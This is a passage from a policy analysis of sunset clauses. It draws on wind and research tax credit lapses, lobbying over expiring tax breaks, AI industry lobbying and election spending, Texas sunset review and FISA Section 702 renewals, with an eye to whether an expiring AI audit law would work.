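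The figures below for the years up to 2004 come from *Blowing It*, an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, and the later figures come from the wind industry's trade association.

| Year | Status of the credit | New wind capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | In force all year, after renewal in December 1999 | 43 |
| 2001 | In force, due to expire in December | about 1,700 |
| 2002 | Lapsed until March | 410 |
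| 2003 | In force, due to expire in December | about 1,700 |
| 2004 | Lapsed until October | 480 |
| 2012 | In force, due to expire in December | 13,131 |
| 2013 | Renewed on 2 January | 1,087 |
| 2014 | Lapsed until December | 4,850 |

Construction could collapse even while the credit was available. In 2000 the credit was in force all year, yet developers built almost nothing. In 2013 Congress renewed it two days into the year, and construction still fell by 92 percent. RMI, an energy research organisation, notes that the industry installed no large turbines in the second quarter of that year.

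Part of the reason is that developers had pulled projects forward into the year before, and part is that wind farms take a long time to plan. TriplePundit's *U.S. Wind Energy Could Double, But It's Deja-vu All Over Again* (2014) quotes the trade association's explanation that suppliers had already slowed down in the months before the expected expiry and then needed months to recover. For an industry like this, a renewal vote on the last day comes about a year too late. The average for 2012 and 2013 was about 7,100 megawatts a year, and neither year's figure alone is a good measure of the credit's effect.

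Many people in the industry concluded from the slumps that wind power could not survive without the credit. Barradale argues in *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* that this was a mistake. Most wind farms sold their electricity to a utility under a contract of about twenty years, and lenders rarely financed a wind farm without one. In her example, a wind farm produces electricity for 5 cents a unit and the credit is worth 2 cents. If the developer is certain to get the credit, it can sell for 3 cents. If the credit is certain to be gone, the developer can sell for 5 cents, and a utility that values wind power at 5 cents or more will buy.

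When renewal is uncertain, the developer and the utility can't agree on a price. The developer can't accept less than 5 cents, because its lenders assume that the credit won't return. The utility won't pay more than 3 cents, because the developer would then get a windfall if Congress renewed the credit, so the utility waits. In Barradale's account, construction collapses because the credit might return, and ending it for good would do less damage.

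One utility provides some direct evidence for this. It asked for bids while renewal was uncertain, and requested two prices from each developer, one with the credit and one without. The prices differed by exactly the value of the credit. A contract with two prices would seem to solve the problem, but people in the industry told Barradale that utilities didn't want regulators or Congress to know what they would do without the credit. Her model leaves out the cost of waiting, and a utility that urgently needed electricity might well pay 5 cents. The model explains the sudden slumps better than it supports her stronger claim that they had nothing to do with the economics of wind.

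Factors other than the credit also influenced construction. EC&M attributes the industry's booms and slumps almost entirely to the stop-start credit, but the EIA also describes state laws that required utilities to buy renewable power. Capacity grew steadily for several years from 2005, after Congress began renewing the credit before it expired, but more states also adopted such requirements over that period. Construction fell in 2010 even though the credit was in force, partly because the recession had left fewer investors with enough taxable profit to use it.

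### A deadline for starting work

In January 2013 Congress changed the deadline for the wind tax credit so that a wind farm qualified if its developer had started construction in time, even if it wasn't yet producing electricity. Developers then rushed to start projects rather than finish them. They completed very little in 2013 but had a record 12,000 megawatts under construction at the end of the year. Inside Climate News' *Wind Industry, Riding Tax-Credit Rollercoaster, Reports Year of Growth* explains that many of these projects were completed in 2014.

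The credit expired again at the end of 2013, and Congress did not renew it until December 2014, for projects that started by the end of that month. The EIA expected little construction beyond what developers had already planned. A renewal like that mostly pays developers for decisions they have already made, as the credit in the earlier example does for the project worth 110.

The latest deadline comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax law that Congress passed in July 2025. Wind and solar credits had been due to last through 2032. Under the new law, a project can qualify only if it started construction by 4 July 2026 or is running by the end of 2027. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Applauds End of New Federal Wind and Solar Subsidies* (2026) confirms the construction deadline. The US credit for chip factories also depends on when construction starts.

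Solar and wind developers rushed again to qualify for clean energy tax credits before the deadline. Shortly before it, *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* (Groom, 2026) reported that solar developers had secured subsidies for enough projects to nearly double the country's solar capacity. Wind turbine orders between April and June were the highest in three years, according to *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (Marketplace, 2026). In June, only weeks before the deadline, a court struck down the tax agency's guidance on the credits. Acharya expected this to make little difference in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (2026), presumably because most developers had already made their plans.

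A project that has secured a subsidy may never be completed. Starting work costs far less than finishing it, so a developer can start several projects to keep its options open and complete only the best. *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out* (Marshall, 2026) suggests that the deadline might not cause a massive disruption, since many large solar developers had prepared well ahead. Growing demand for electricity from AI data centres also encouraged construction in 2026, so the credits can't explain all of it. David Victor, a professor of public policy, told Marketplace that if AI companies build more slowly, developers will probably postpone or cancel many of these projects. It is too early to say how large the slump after this deadline will be.

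The same law ended the credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of new electric cars on 30 September 2025. According to the research company Cox Automotive, Americans bought about 438,000 electric cars between July and September, a record, and about 234,000 between October and December. Sales for the whole year were about 2 percent lower than in 2024.

Some of that fall was a timing shift, because people who would have bought a car in November had bought it in September. But an electric car also cost some buyers $7,500 more in November, and some of them would have chosen a petrol car or kept their old one. We can't separate these effects using one quarter's sales. If the timing shift was the main cause, sales should have recovered within a few quarters, as they did after Cash for Clunkers, whereas they should have stayed low if the main cause was the higher price. The credit also ended everywhere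 in the country on the same day, so there is no easy comparison group.

### When a practice outlives the payment

A company will continue a practice after the incentive for it expires if continuing costs less than stopping. Suppose a temporary grant pays a company to set up a safety-testing laboratory, which then costs $3 million a year to run. When the grant ends, the company will keep the laboratory if customers have come to rely on the tests and would withdraw $5 million a year in business without them, but will close it if they would withdraw only $1 million.

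One-off costs of closing, such as severance pay, protect a practice less than they seem to. If closing costs 8 and the interest rate is 10 percent, the company saves only 0.8 a year by putting it off. Staying open also avoids losing 1 a year in business, but the total benefit of 1.8 a year is still less than the 3 a year it costs to run the laboratory. The government's spending on setting up the laboratory no longer matters, except that the company would have to pay that cost again if it closed the laboratory and then changed its mind.

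A wind farm easily passes this test, since most of its cost comes at the start and the wind is free. Its owner therefore has good reason to keep running it after the ten years of credits, but may not build another without them. In May 2006 Barradale surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences and asked what would happen if the credit ended permanently. Fewer than 10 percent thought that no new projects would go ahead, but the average respondent expected only a third as many as with the credit. Developers expected to go ahead with 42 percent of their own projects. These are rough guesses, because fewer than one in ten of the people she contacted answered, and most had an interest in the subject. They suggest that after fourteen years the credit had helped to create an industry that could survive without it, though at a much smaller size.

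Learning can make a practice last by lowering its running cost. Some of the best evidence comes from the Napoleonic Wars, when France tried to block trade with Britain, whose machine-spun cotton was cheaper than France's. The blockade worked better in northern Europe than in the south, so smugglers moved their routes south. British cotton became much harder to get in northern France than in southern France, for reasons that had little to do with how good either region was at spinning.

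In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), Réka Juhász finds that the French regions better protected from British competition during the Napoleonic Wars expanded mechanised cotton spinning more. They still led in mechanised spinning decades after the blockade ended, and they had higher industrial output per person up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. However, France continued to restrict imports of British cotton goods after the wars, so the northern mills lost their extra protection but kept some.

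Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) studies South Korea's drive to build up heavy industries such as steel, shipbuilding and petrochemicals. President Park Chung-hee began the drive in 1973, mainly using cheap loans and tax breaks, and it ended after his assassination in 1979. Lane compared the chosen industries with other manufacturing industries before, during and after the drive. The chosen industries grew faster while the support lasted, and after it ended they kept their lead and became successful exporters. Manufacturers that bought their products also benefited.

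Park's government did not pick the industries at random, and some might have done well anyway. Lane responds that the industries had not been growing unusually fast before 1973, which makes this less likely. The comparison can't show whether the gains were worth the cost.

These studies show that temporary support can have lasting effects. They are weaker evidence about the effect of an expiry date, because French mill owners didn't know when the blockade would end and Korean manufacturers could not have predicted the assassination. If they had known that support would stop after three years, they might have built less, or only what would pay for itself in that time. The lasting effects also came from factories and skills that could earn money without support. Companies will be less likely to keep publishing risk reports or paying for audits once a duty to do so expires, unless customers,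 insurers or investors come to demand them.

### What an uncertainty index can measure

The best-known attempt to measure policy uncertainty is the index that Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis describe in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). Its main US component counts newspaper articles that mention the economy, uncertainty and some aspect of policy. The broader US version adds disagreement among economic forecasters and a measure of federal tax provisions due to expire in the next ten years. The tax measure makes up one-sixth of the total. It weights each provision by the money at stake and halves that weight for each additional year until the provision expires.

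The tax component measures how much of the tax code has an end date and how soon those dates will arrive, but not whether anyone doubts that Congress will renew the provisions. The research credit kept expiring and being renewed for more than thirty years, and most companies must eventually have expected it to come back after some lobbying. The component would still count each approaching deadline as uncertainty. If Congress made a hundred safe tax breaks temporary to satisfy a budget rule, measured uncertainty would rise even if no company changed its plans.

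The index also leaves out the risk that Congress will change a law before its end date. At the start of 2025 the wind credit had about eight years left, so its weight in the index would have been close to zero, but Congress cut the credit short that July.

Baker, Bloom and Davis find that when their policy uncertainty index rises, investment and hiring fall in companies that depend heavily on government spending. This result uses the index's newspaper component, so it isn't evidence about expiring tax breaks. Newspapers also write more about policy uncertainty when the economy is in trouble for other reasons, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the uncertainty.

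An investor deciding whether to hurry or wait needs to know how likely renewal is. Surveys come closer to measuring this than the number of expiring provisions or the money at stake, neither of which measures it at all. House and Shapiro report that in January 2004, 62 percent of business economists expected Congress to extend bonus depreciation beyond the end of the year, but Congress let it expire.

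## Do repeated expiry dates breed lobbying?

Congress created a tax credit for company research in 1981 and set it to expire after 1985 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*). By early 2015 Congress had extended the credit 16 times but significantly modified it only 5 times (Congressional Research Service, *Research Tax Credit*, 2015). Congress made it permanent later that year.

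Leaders of both parties wanted to keep the credit, yet lawmakers had to renew it about every two years. Critics suspect that lawmakers kept it temporary on purpose, because each deadline gave companies a reason to hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns. If they are right, a sunset clause in an AI law could also encourage lobbying and donations.

### Paying for last year's research

At the end of 2013 the research credit expired along with dozens of other tax breaks. *Breaking the Spell of Tax Budget Magic* (2014) describes more than fifty such provisions as stuck in an "effective tax abyss", because Congress would neither make them permanent nor repeal them. On 19 December 2014 President Obama signed a law that revived most of them for the whole of 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions that Expired in 2014 (“Tax Extenders”)*, but the research credit expired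 again twelve days later.

As with the wind credit that December, the renewal came too late to influence most of the year's decisions, so it changed behaviour only at companies that had expected it. The Congressional Research Service estimates that today's credit is worth about 8 percent of the cost of additional research. At that rate, three companies with different expectations could all claim the full 8 percent after the vote, but only the one sure of renewal would have planned as if additional research cost 8 percent less. One that gave renewal an even chance would have planned on a 4 percent discount, and one that expected no renewal would have ignored the credit.

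After enough retroactive renewals, companies will count on the next one, and a temporary credit will influence them almost as much as a permanent one. But then nobody takes the deadline seriously, so Congress has little reason to review the credit and companies have little reason to justify it. A government that wants leverage from an expiry date has to let the credit lapse occasionally, which makes companies less willing to rely on it.

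### What still expires

The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimate the cost of tax laws for Congress, publishes lists of tax provisions with end dates. Kysar drew her figures on the growth of temporary tax laws from these lists. The list for 2009 to 2020 contains 251 provisions. In 2015 Congress seemed to be moving away from short extensions, but the Center for Public Integrity's *Congress packed budget bill with special breaks for Washington insiders* reports that the shift didn't last.

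The most expensive expiring provisions of recent years came from the 2017 tax law. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Provisions in the “Tax Cuts and Jobs Act” (TCJA, P.L. 115-97)* gives an official estimate that extending all of them would cost $4.0 trillion from 2025 to 2034. In July 2025 Congress made the biggest of them permanent. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025) estimated that keeping the lower income tax rates would cost $2.19 trillion over ten years, and that keeping and enlarging the higher standard deduction, the amount most people can earn untaxed, would cost $1.42 trillion. The 2025 law also created a temporary deduction for older people.

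KPMG's *JCT list of expiring federal tax provisions, 2025–2035* (2026) announced the Joint Committee on Taxation's latest list in January. The list begins with provisions that had just lapsed, including, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *JCT Underscores Remaining Tax Extenders*, a credit for hiring people who struggle to find work and special write-offs for motor-racing tracks and film productions. Bloomberg Government's *Targeted Tax Breaks Expire After Lawmaker Inaction* (2026) found that lobbyists for racetrack owners and film studios were already looking for a bill that could include a retroactive renewal.

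### The rent-extraction argument

One explanation for these short terms is that they suit the politicians who set them. Fred McChesney's book *Money for Nothing* (1997) argues that politicians can profit by threatening to take away something valuable and then accepting rewards for leaving it alone. He called this rent extraction. The "rents" are the campaign contributions, votes and other benefits that politicians collect from interest groups.

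Kysar applied the idea to expiring tax breaks in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), and again in her later case against temporary laws. She argues that an expiry date makes the threat to end a tax break more believable, because letting a tax break lapse is easier than repealing it. US law also limits how much a donor can give to a candidate for each election, so a legislator can collect more from a donor who needs help every two years than from one who needs it once.

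Kysar's evidence is mostly anecdotal, as she says. One lobbyist described telling clients that a permanent break was "a real long shot", winning them a one-year extension, and being rehired by the grateful clients. A member of Congress, asked why the extenders weren't permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Kysar also points out that when President Obama proposed making the research credit permanent, Senate Republicans wrote to ask him for an improved extension instead.

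The lobbyist's trick in these stories works only on clients who overestimate the danger that their tax break will expire. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues both that Congress uses expiry dates to pass laws that are in effect permanent and that the resulting uncertainty lets legislators extract rents. These claims are in tension, because a company that had seen the research credit renewed repeatedly should have been hard to frighten, although it could never be certain that the next package would include its own tax break.

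Budget rules can also explain short extensions without extortion. In 2014 the advocacy group Americans for Tax Fairness, using Congressional Budget Office data, put the cost of the extenders at $46 billion for one year and about $700 billion over ten. A senator who preferred a short extension might have been protecting a source of donations or had no way to pay for a permanent extension.

The limit on donations looks like a particularly weak part of the argument. Kysar calculates from 2008 data that, on average, only about 12 percent of the money senators received from political action committees came in donations of $5,000 or more. She uses the figure to show that each senator has just a few big donors worth cultivating. But $5,000 is usually the most that such a committee can give a candidate for one election, so most of the money came from committees that could have given more at once.

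George Yin, a law professor who favours some temporary laws, doubts that legislators need expiry dates to attract donors, because they can threaten to change a lasting law and companies will always want something else from them. Kysar replies that a threat to repeal is less convincing, and that only a few groups in any district care enough to pay heavily.

### What permanence is worth

Suppose a tax break is worth $100 million a year to an industry. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent break is worth $2 billion today, which is $100 million divided by 0.05. If the industry spends 1 percent of a break's value on lobbying, it will spend $20 million once to make the break permanent, or $1 million each year to renew a one-year break. At the same discount rate, $1 million a year forever is also worth $20 million today. In this simple case, expiry dates spread the lobbying out without increasing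 its total value.

Small changes to the example can determine which option costs more. If every campaign also has a fixed cost of $500,000 for building a coalition and briefing legislators, yearly renewals cost the equivalent of $30 million, while a single campaign for permanence costs $20.5 million. But an industry also has to defend a permanent break. If it spends another $600,000 a year watching for repeal bills, permanence costs $32.5 million, more than yearly renewals.

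The industry may also be unwilling to pay so much for permanence, since no legislature can promise that its successors will keep a law. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that Congress will repeal the break for good, the break is worth only $600 million. Kysar cites earlier work in which McChesney and Richard Doernberg use this risk to explain why companies may prefer a series of short deals to a long one. We can't determine from theory alone whether expiry raises total lobbying, because that depends on what renewal and defence cost.

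### Evidence from visas and tax filings

The most careful evidence comes from immigration law. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013) used lobbyists' official disclosure reports to track 3,260 listed US companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent lobbied at all during that period, but a company that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next. Kerr and his colleagues attribute much of this persistence to the difficulty of starting, since a new entrant has to find lobbyists, learn the rules and build relationships with policymakers.

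They then examined what happened when a law on H-1B visas expired. Companies use these visas to hire skilled foreign workers, and Congress limits how many the government can issue each year. Laws passed in 1998 and 2000 had raised the limit from 65,000 to 195,000, but it fell back to 65,000 in 2004. Because Congress had chosen the date years earlier, the fall wasn't a response to what companies were doing in 2004, which makes it easier to separate cause from effect.

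For this part of the study, Kerr and colleagues followed 171 companies that produced many patents. They estimated each company's need for the visas from its applications to hire foreign workers and from the share of its inventors with Chinese or Indian names. The proportion of companies lobbying on skilled immigration doubled from 6 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2004 and stayed high for the next two years. Companies that relied more on foreign workers reacted more strongly.

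But the expiry mainly led companies that already lobbied to take up another issue, and it brought in almost no new ones. Every company that lobbied on skilled immigration in 2004 had lobbied on some issue in 2003. Among all 3,260 companies, only Nike took up skilled immigration after the expiry without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years. Kerr and colleagues also found no significant change in whether companies lobbied at all.

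The doubling amounts to only about ten companies. The study also covers a single expiry, so it can't show what happens when a deadline returns every year or two. It mainly measures whether a company lobbied on the issue, not whether the company spent more in total.

The timing also fits the rent-extraction argument badly. If companies pay to prevent an expiry, they should lobby hardest before the date, but there was little extra lobbying in 2003. Kerr and colleagues suggest that companies were unconcerned because Congress had raised the limit quickly before and they were using less than half of the available visas in 2003. Companies seem to have lobbied in response to a shortage of visas, and an earlier repeal that caused the same shortage might have had the same effect.

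Tax lobbyists started before the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire. Roll Call's *Tax lobbying ramps up in third quarter ahead of elections* (2024) found that mentions of the expiring cuts in lobbying reports rose by 67 percent between the first and third quarters of 2024, when most of the cuts had more than a year left to run.

Early in 2025 the lobbying spread to tax breaks that were not about to expire. According to Roll Call's *First quarter tax lobbying bonanza as reconciliation beckons* (2025), Ford, Volkswagen and Kia expanded their tax lobbying, in some cases naming the credits for electric vehicles. Those credits had years left, but Congress was considering an early repeal. An investment firm hired lobbyists to watch for changes to the tax treatment of fund managers' profits, which had no expiry date. This supports Yin's point that legislators can threaten lasting laws too. It also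 suggests that one large expiry can cause lobbying well beyond the expiring law, because the renewal bill gives Congress an occasion to change other provisions.

Disclosure reports are an imperfect record of lobbying over expiring tax breaks. Cunningham (2025), in *Lobbying Report Compliance*, finds that only 68.4 percent of reports on tax lobbying fully comply with the disclosure rules. Filers may also list an expiring tax break among many other issues without stating how much they spent on each.

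Counts by advocacy groups are even weaker evidence. *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the “GE Loophole”* (Gural and Clemente, 2014), written for Americans for Tax Fairness, counted 1,359 lobbyists from 373 companies and trade associations who reported working on the extenders between January 2011 and September 2013, more than a tenth of all registered federal lobbyists. The numbers come from official filings and are probably about right, but the report does not compare them with lobbying on permanent tax breaks of similar value. It also calculates that General Electric received $24 in tax refunds for every dollar it spent on lobbying, but it does so by dividing all of the company's refunds by all of its lobbying costs, as if lobbying had caused every refund.

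Deadlines clearly attract lobbyists to particular issues. There is much less evidence that they increase lobbying overall, and none of these studies shows that legislators choose short terms in order to raise money.

### Who turns up at renewal

Small groups with a lot at stake usually organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. One of the extenders let banks and other companies postpone US tax on some financial income from abroad. Gural and Clemente put its cost at $62.5 billion over ten years, or about $20 a year for each American. Few taxpayers would lobby over $20 a year, but General Electric had told its investors that its tax rate would rise significantly without the break. Thirty companies and trade associations did 98 percent of the reported lobbying on it.

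An expiry date at least makes the beneficiaries of a subsidy ask for it again, and if they fail, the public keeps the money. An expiry date on a burden, such as a rule that makes AI developers pay for safety audits, has the opposite effect. A few companies bear the cost, while the benefit is spread across everyone the audits might protect. When the rule is due to expire, the public has to organise to keep it, and the companies only have to stop Congress from voting to renew it. Stopping a vote can be cheap, so low spending before the deadline wouldn't mean that the industry had little influence.

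Some burdens do have well-organised defenders. Licensed auditors would want Congress to renew a law that required companies to hire them, much as drug companies support renewing the fees that pay for faster reviews of their medicines. Developers might also lobby to renew the parts of a law that suit them, such as the preemption clause in the June 2026 draft.

Well-organised beneficiaries don't always get their tax breaks renewed before they expire. At the end of 2025 the write-offs for racetracks and films lapsed, along with a larger tax credit that helped millions of people buy health insurance. By mid-January the House had passed a bill to revive the health credit, as Deloitte's *Tax News & Views* (2026) reported. Lobbyists for the smaller breaks were hoping to attach them to a bill like that one. The health credit's benefits were spread widely, but its loss was large and visible enough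 to get Congress's attention.

### What AI companies spend

AI companies have sharply increased their lobbying even though there is no federal frontier AI law to renew. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than four times its 2024 level, and that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million, up almost 70 percent. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Larger technology companies spent more, including Meta ($7.1 million) and Amazon ($4.4 million), but they also lobby on many subjects besides AI.

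Lobbying spending kept growing through the year. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter on issues including AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to disclosures totaled in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

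Broader totals depend on what counts as AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. *Generative Influence*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts more than 3,500 AI lobbyists that year, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. That count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, so it is a better measure of how many organisations care about AI than of how hard they pushed.

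The industry's election spending was larger than the developers' lobbying budgets. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, gives a higher figure of more than $180 million in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), but that figure counts donations rather than spending and includes donations to groups that don't disclose their donors.

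Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI safety law who was running for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

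This money doesn't fit Kysar's account of why legislators would prefer short terms. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Donors who can spend that much at once don't need repeated deadlines to get around a contribution limit of a few thousand dollars, though a legislator might still want them to worry about the next vote.

It is also unclear how much the spending achieved. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost in November. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

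The public can therefore get involved in large numbers when an AI question is simple and affects them directly. A vote on renewing audit rules would be neither simple nor direct in its effects, and few people outside the industry would know the date. The visa study suggests that the developers would be ready, because they already employ lobbyists who could switch to the issue within months. Small audit firms and citizens' groups that had never lobbied before would probably stay out. But if the developers were still as divided as they were in 2026, some of the best-funded lobbyists might argue for renewal.

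## Does an expiry date make lawmakers review and correct a rule?

Supporters of expiry dates often accept that deadlines attract lobbyists, but argue that lawmakers who must vote on a rule again will check how it has worked and fix it. Texas has relied on this idea for almost fifty years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* calls an agency's approaching end date a "strong incentive" for legislators to examine the agency closely.

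A second vote alone doesn't ensure that lawmakers review and correct a rule, as Congress showed by routinely renewing the research credit many times. Someone has to collect evidence before the deadline, and lawmakers have to change the rule in response to that evidence. How often this happens depends heavily on who reviews the rule.

### How Texas reviews an agency

Most Texas agencies covered by the state's 1977 Sunset Act close on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another twelve years. The review begins almost two years before the legislature has to decide. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the agency first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff, which the Texas Comptroller put at about 30 people, then study the agency, starting with whether Texas still needs it. They also take confidential comments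 from people who deal with the agency, and then publish a report.

The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public. They hold a public hearing on the staff report and vote at a second meeting on what to recommend. Their recommendations become a bill, which goes through the legislature like any other, so legislators can add or remove provisions. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

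Sunset review in Texas mainly repairs agencies and only occasionally closes them. The state's sunset commission has reviewed 603 agencies and programmes since 1977. The legislature has abolished 42 of them and merged 54, so about five out of six survived as separate bodies. Since 2001, the legislature has adopted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations for changes in state law.

These are the commission's own figures, and adopting a recommendation doesn't necessarily improve an agency. The commission expects its latest reviews to save the state about $135 million over five years. That total depends almost entirely on one staff estimate, that the prison system will save $147 million by moving inmates through rehabilitation programmes on a shorter timetable. The total is lower than $147 million because of costs elsewhere.

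The 2018 and 2019 review of the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission is more persuasive evidence. The review staff found that Texas still regulated alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935, and the legislature cut the licence and permit types from 75 to 36. Supporters of an expiring AI law hope for this sort of correction. But Texas had been running sunset reviews for about forty years by then, so the process was slow to fix the problem.

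The threat of closure is real, though an agency's work may continue after it closes. In 2025 the commission found that the Texas Lottery Commission had been passive in important parts of its job, and legislators passed neither of the two bills that would have kept the agency open. It closed that September. A separate law moved the lottery to another department, included many of the reviewers' recommendations, and gave the lottery a new end date in 2029.

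The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that interest groups use sunset bills to expand government because the deadline makes legislators feel they must pass them. It wants to remove the parts of the act that create this pressure. *Agency Heads’ Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and more support from the people they serve can easily resist change.

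The Texas timetable would be hard to fit into a three-year AI law. Reviews of the agencies due in 2027 began in September 2025, and the legislature will consider the bills until June 2027, about 21 months later. Under the June 2026 draft of the federal AI bill, a review of that length would have had to begin 15 months after enactment. By then, the main duties would have applied to developers for only three months, and the reviewers might not have seen a completed audit. They could have gathered more evidence during the review, but they would have had to choose their questions before they knew much about how the law was working.

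### Why many states gave it up

Early results in other states were moderately encouraging. Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) surveyed the states that had adopted sunset review and found it had led to some agency closures and, more importantly, to many changes in how agencies worked. In a Common Cause survey kept by the Alaska Legislature, two-thirds of respondents from sunset states thought agencies had become more efficient and accountable, and at least one-sixth of the states conducting reviews could document savings. Both surveys relied on the states' own reports, and people who run a review process may be inclined to think well of it.

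Closures seem to have slowed early. The states had abolished 271 boards and agencies by 1982, six years after Colorado began, and 325 by January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, the rate fell from about 45 a year to about 8. Legislators probably closed the most obviously useless boards first, leaving fewer for the second round of reviews.

Thorough reviews also took substantial resources. Alabama's legislature took on so many reviews that it couldn't evaluate agencies seriously. Colorado did better with a narrower programme for regulatory agencies. *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976-1981* (March, 1982) concludes that the state made mistakes but eventually developed a process that was worth its cost.

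South Carolina ended its sunset programme in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). That was a harsh test, because it gave no credit for improvements to the agencies that survived. But a legislature can count the cost of a review more easily than the benefit of a better licensing board, so other states may well have reasoned the same way.

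In a 2001 survey of 45 states, 32 had tried a sunset process at some point, and half of those had dropped it. Later counts are higher, partly because they use looser definitions. A table for 2010 from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, lists 33 states with some kind of sunset review, but only ten had a comprehensive law, and Florida repealed its law the next year. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* includes a category for states that only put expiry clauses in selected programmes, so a state can have many expiry dates in its laws but hardly anyone assigned to review them.

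Jones and Quandt statistically analysed the results of state sunset laws in a 2025 article. According to the Archbridge Institute's summary, automatic expiry dates bring benefits only if legislators do serious oversight and an agency will actually end unless they act; otherwise the dates become symbolic. The finding fits the history, though the states that kept up intensive reviews may have had better-run legislatures to begin with.

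### Section 702 and its seven extensions

Congress has no equivalent of the Texas commission, so its members and committees do most of the work of reviewing an expiring federal law. One of the most closely watched examples is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 with an end date. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, without a separate court order for each target. A special court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time.

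The agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans. For years, the main dispute has been whether the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) should need a warrant to search the collected material for a particular American.

| When Congress acted | New end date | Changes to the surveillance rules |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | None |
| December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | None |
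| January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | New limits on FBI searches |
| December 2023 | April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 56 changes |
| 18 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | None |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None |

Congress used two of the seven extensions to revise the law. The first of the seven, in 2012, extended the law for five years without revising it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the FISA Amendments Act* records. The other four gave Congress more time. FPRI (2018), a foreign policy think tank, criticized Congress for the way it handled the December 2017 deadline. Congress had known about the deadline all year, but only moved it by 19 days in a stopgap spending law before leaving for the holidays. That delay did lead to a revised law in January, so a short extension doesn't always mean that lawmakers have stopped trying.

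The 2024 renewal of Section 702 is the best evidence that a deadline can lead to real corrections. Reviewers had found that the FBI often broke the rules on searching for Americans and that its supervisors didn't check searches properly. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how Congress responded. Congress required FBI staff to take yearly training and, in most cases, to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American. It also required the deputy director's approval for searches for politicians or journalists, and banned most searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crimes.

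The same law also expanded the government's powers. It let agencies use Section 702 to collect information about the international drug trade, and it let the government demand help from a wider range of businesses. Both those who wanted more surveillance and those who wanted less used the renewal to seek changes.

Congress also arranged for better evidence next time by telling the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to report on FBI searches within 545 days, about six months before the new expiry date. An advocate of sunset clauses would recommend roughly this, but it didn't settle the argument.

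By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 the following year and just 5,518 the year after that, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, says the 2024 reforms had a dramatic effect. But searches had already more than halved in 2023, before Congress passed the reforms, and many of the biggest changes wrote into law rules that the FBI was already following. The FBI may have tightened those rules partly because it knew the law was coming up for renewal. If so, the deadline helped before Congress voted, but we can't tell from the figures why the FBI acted.

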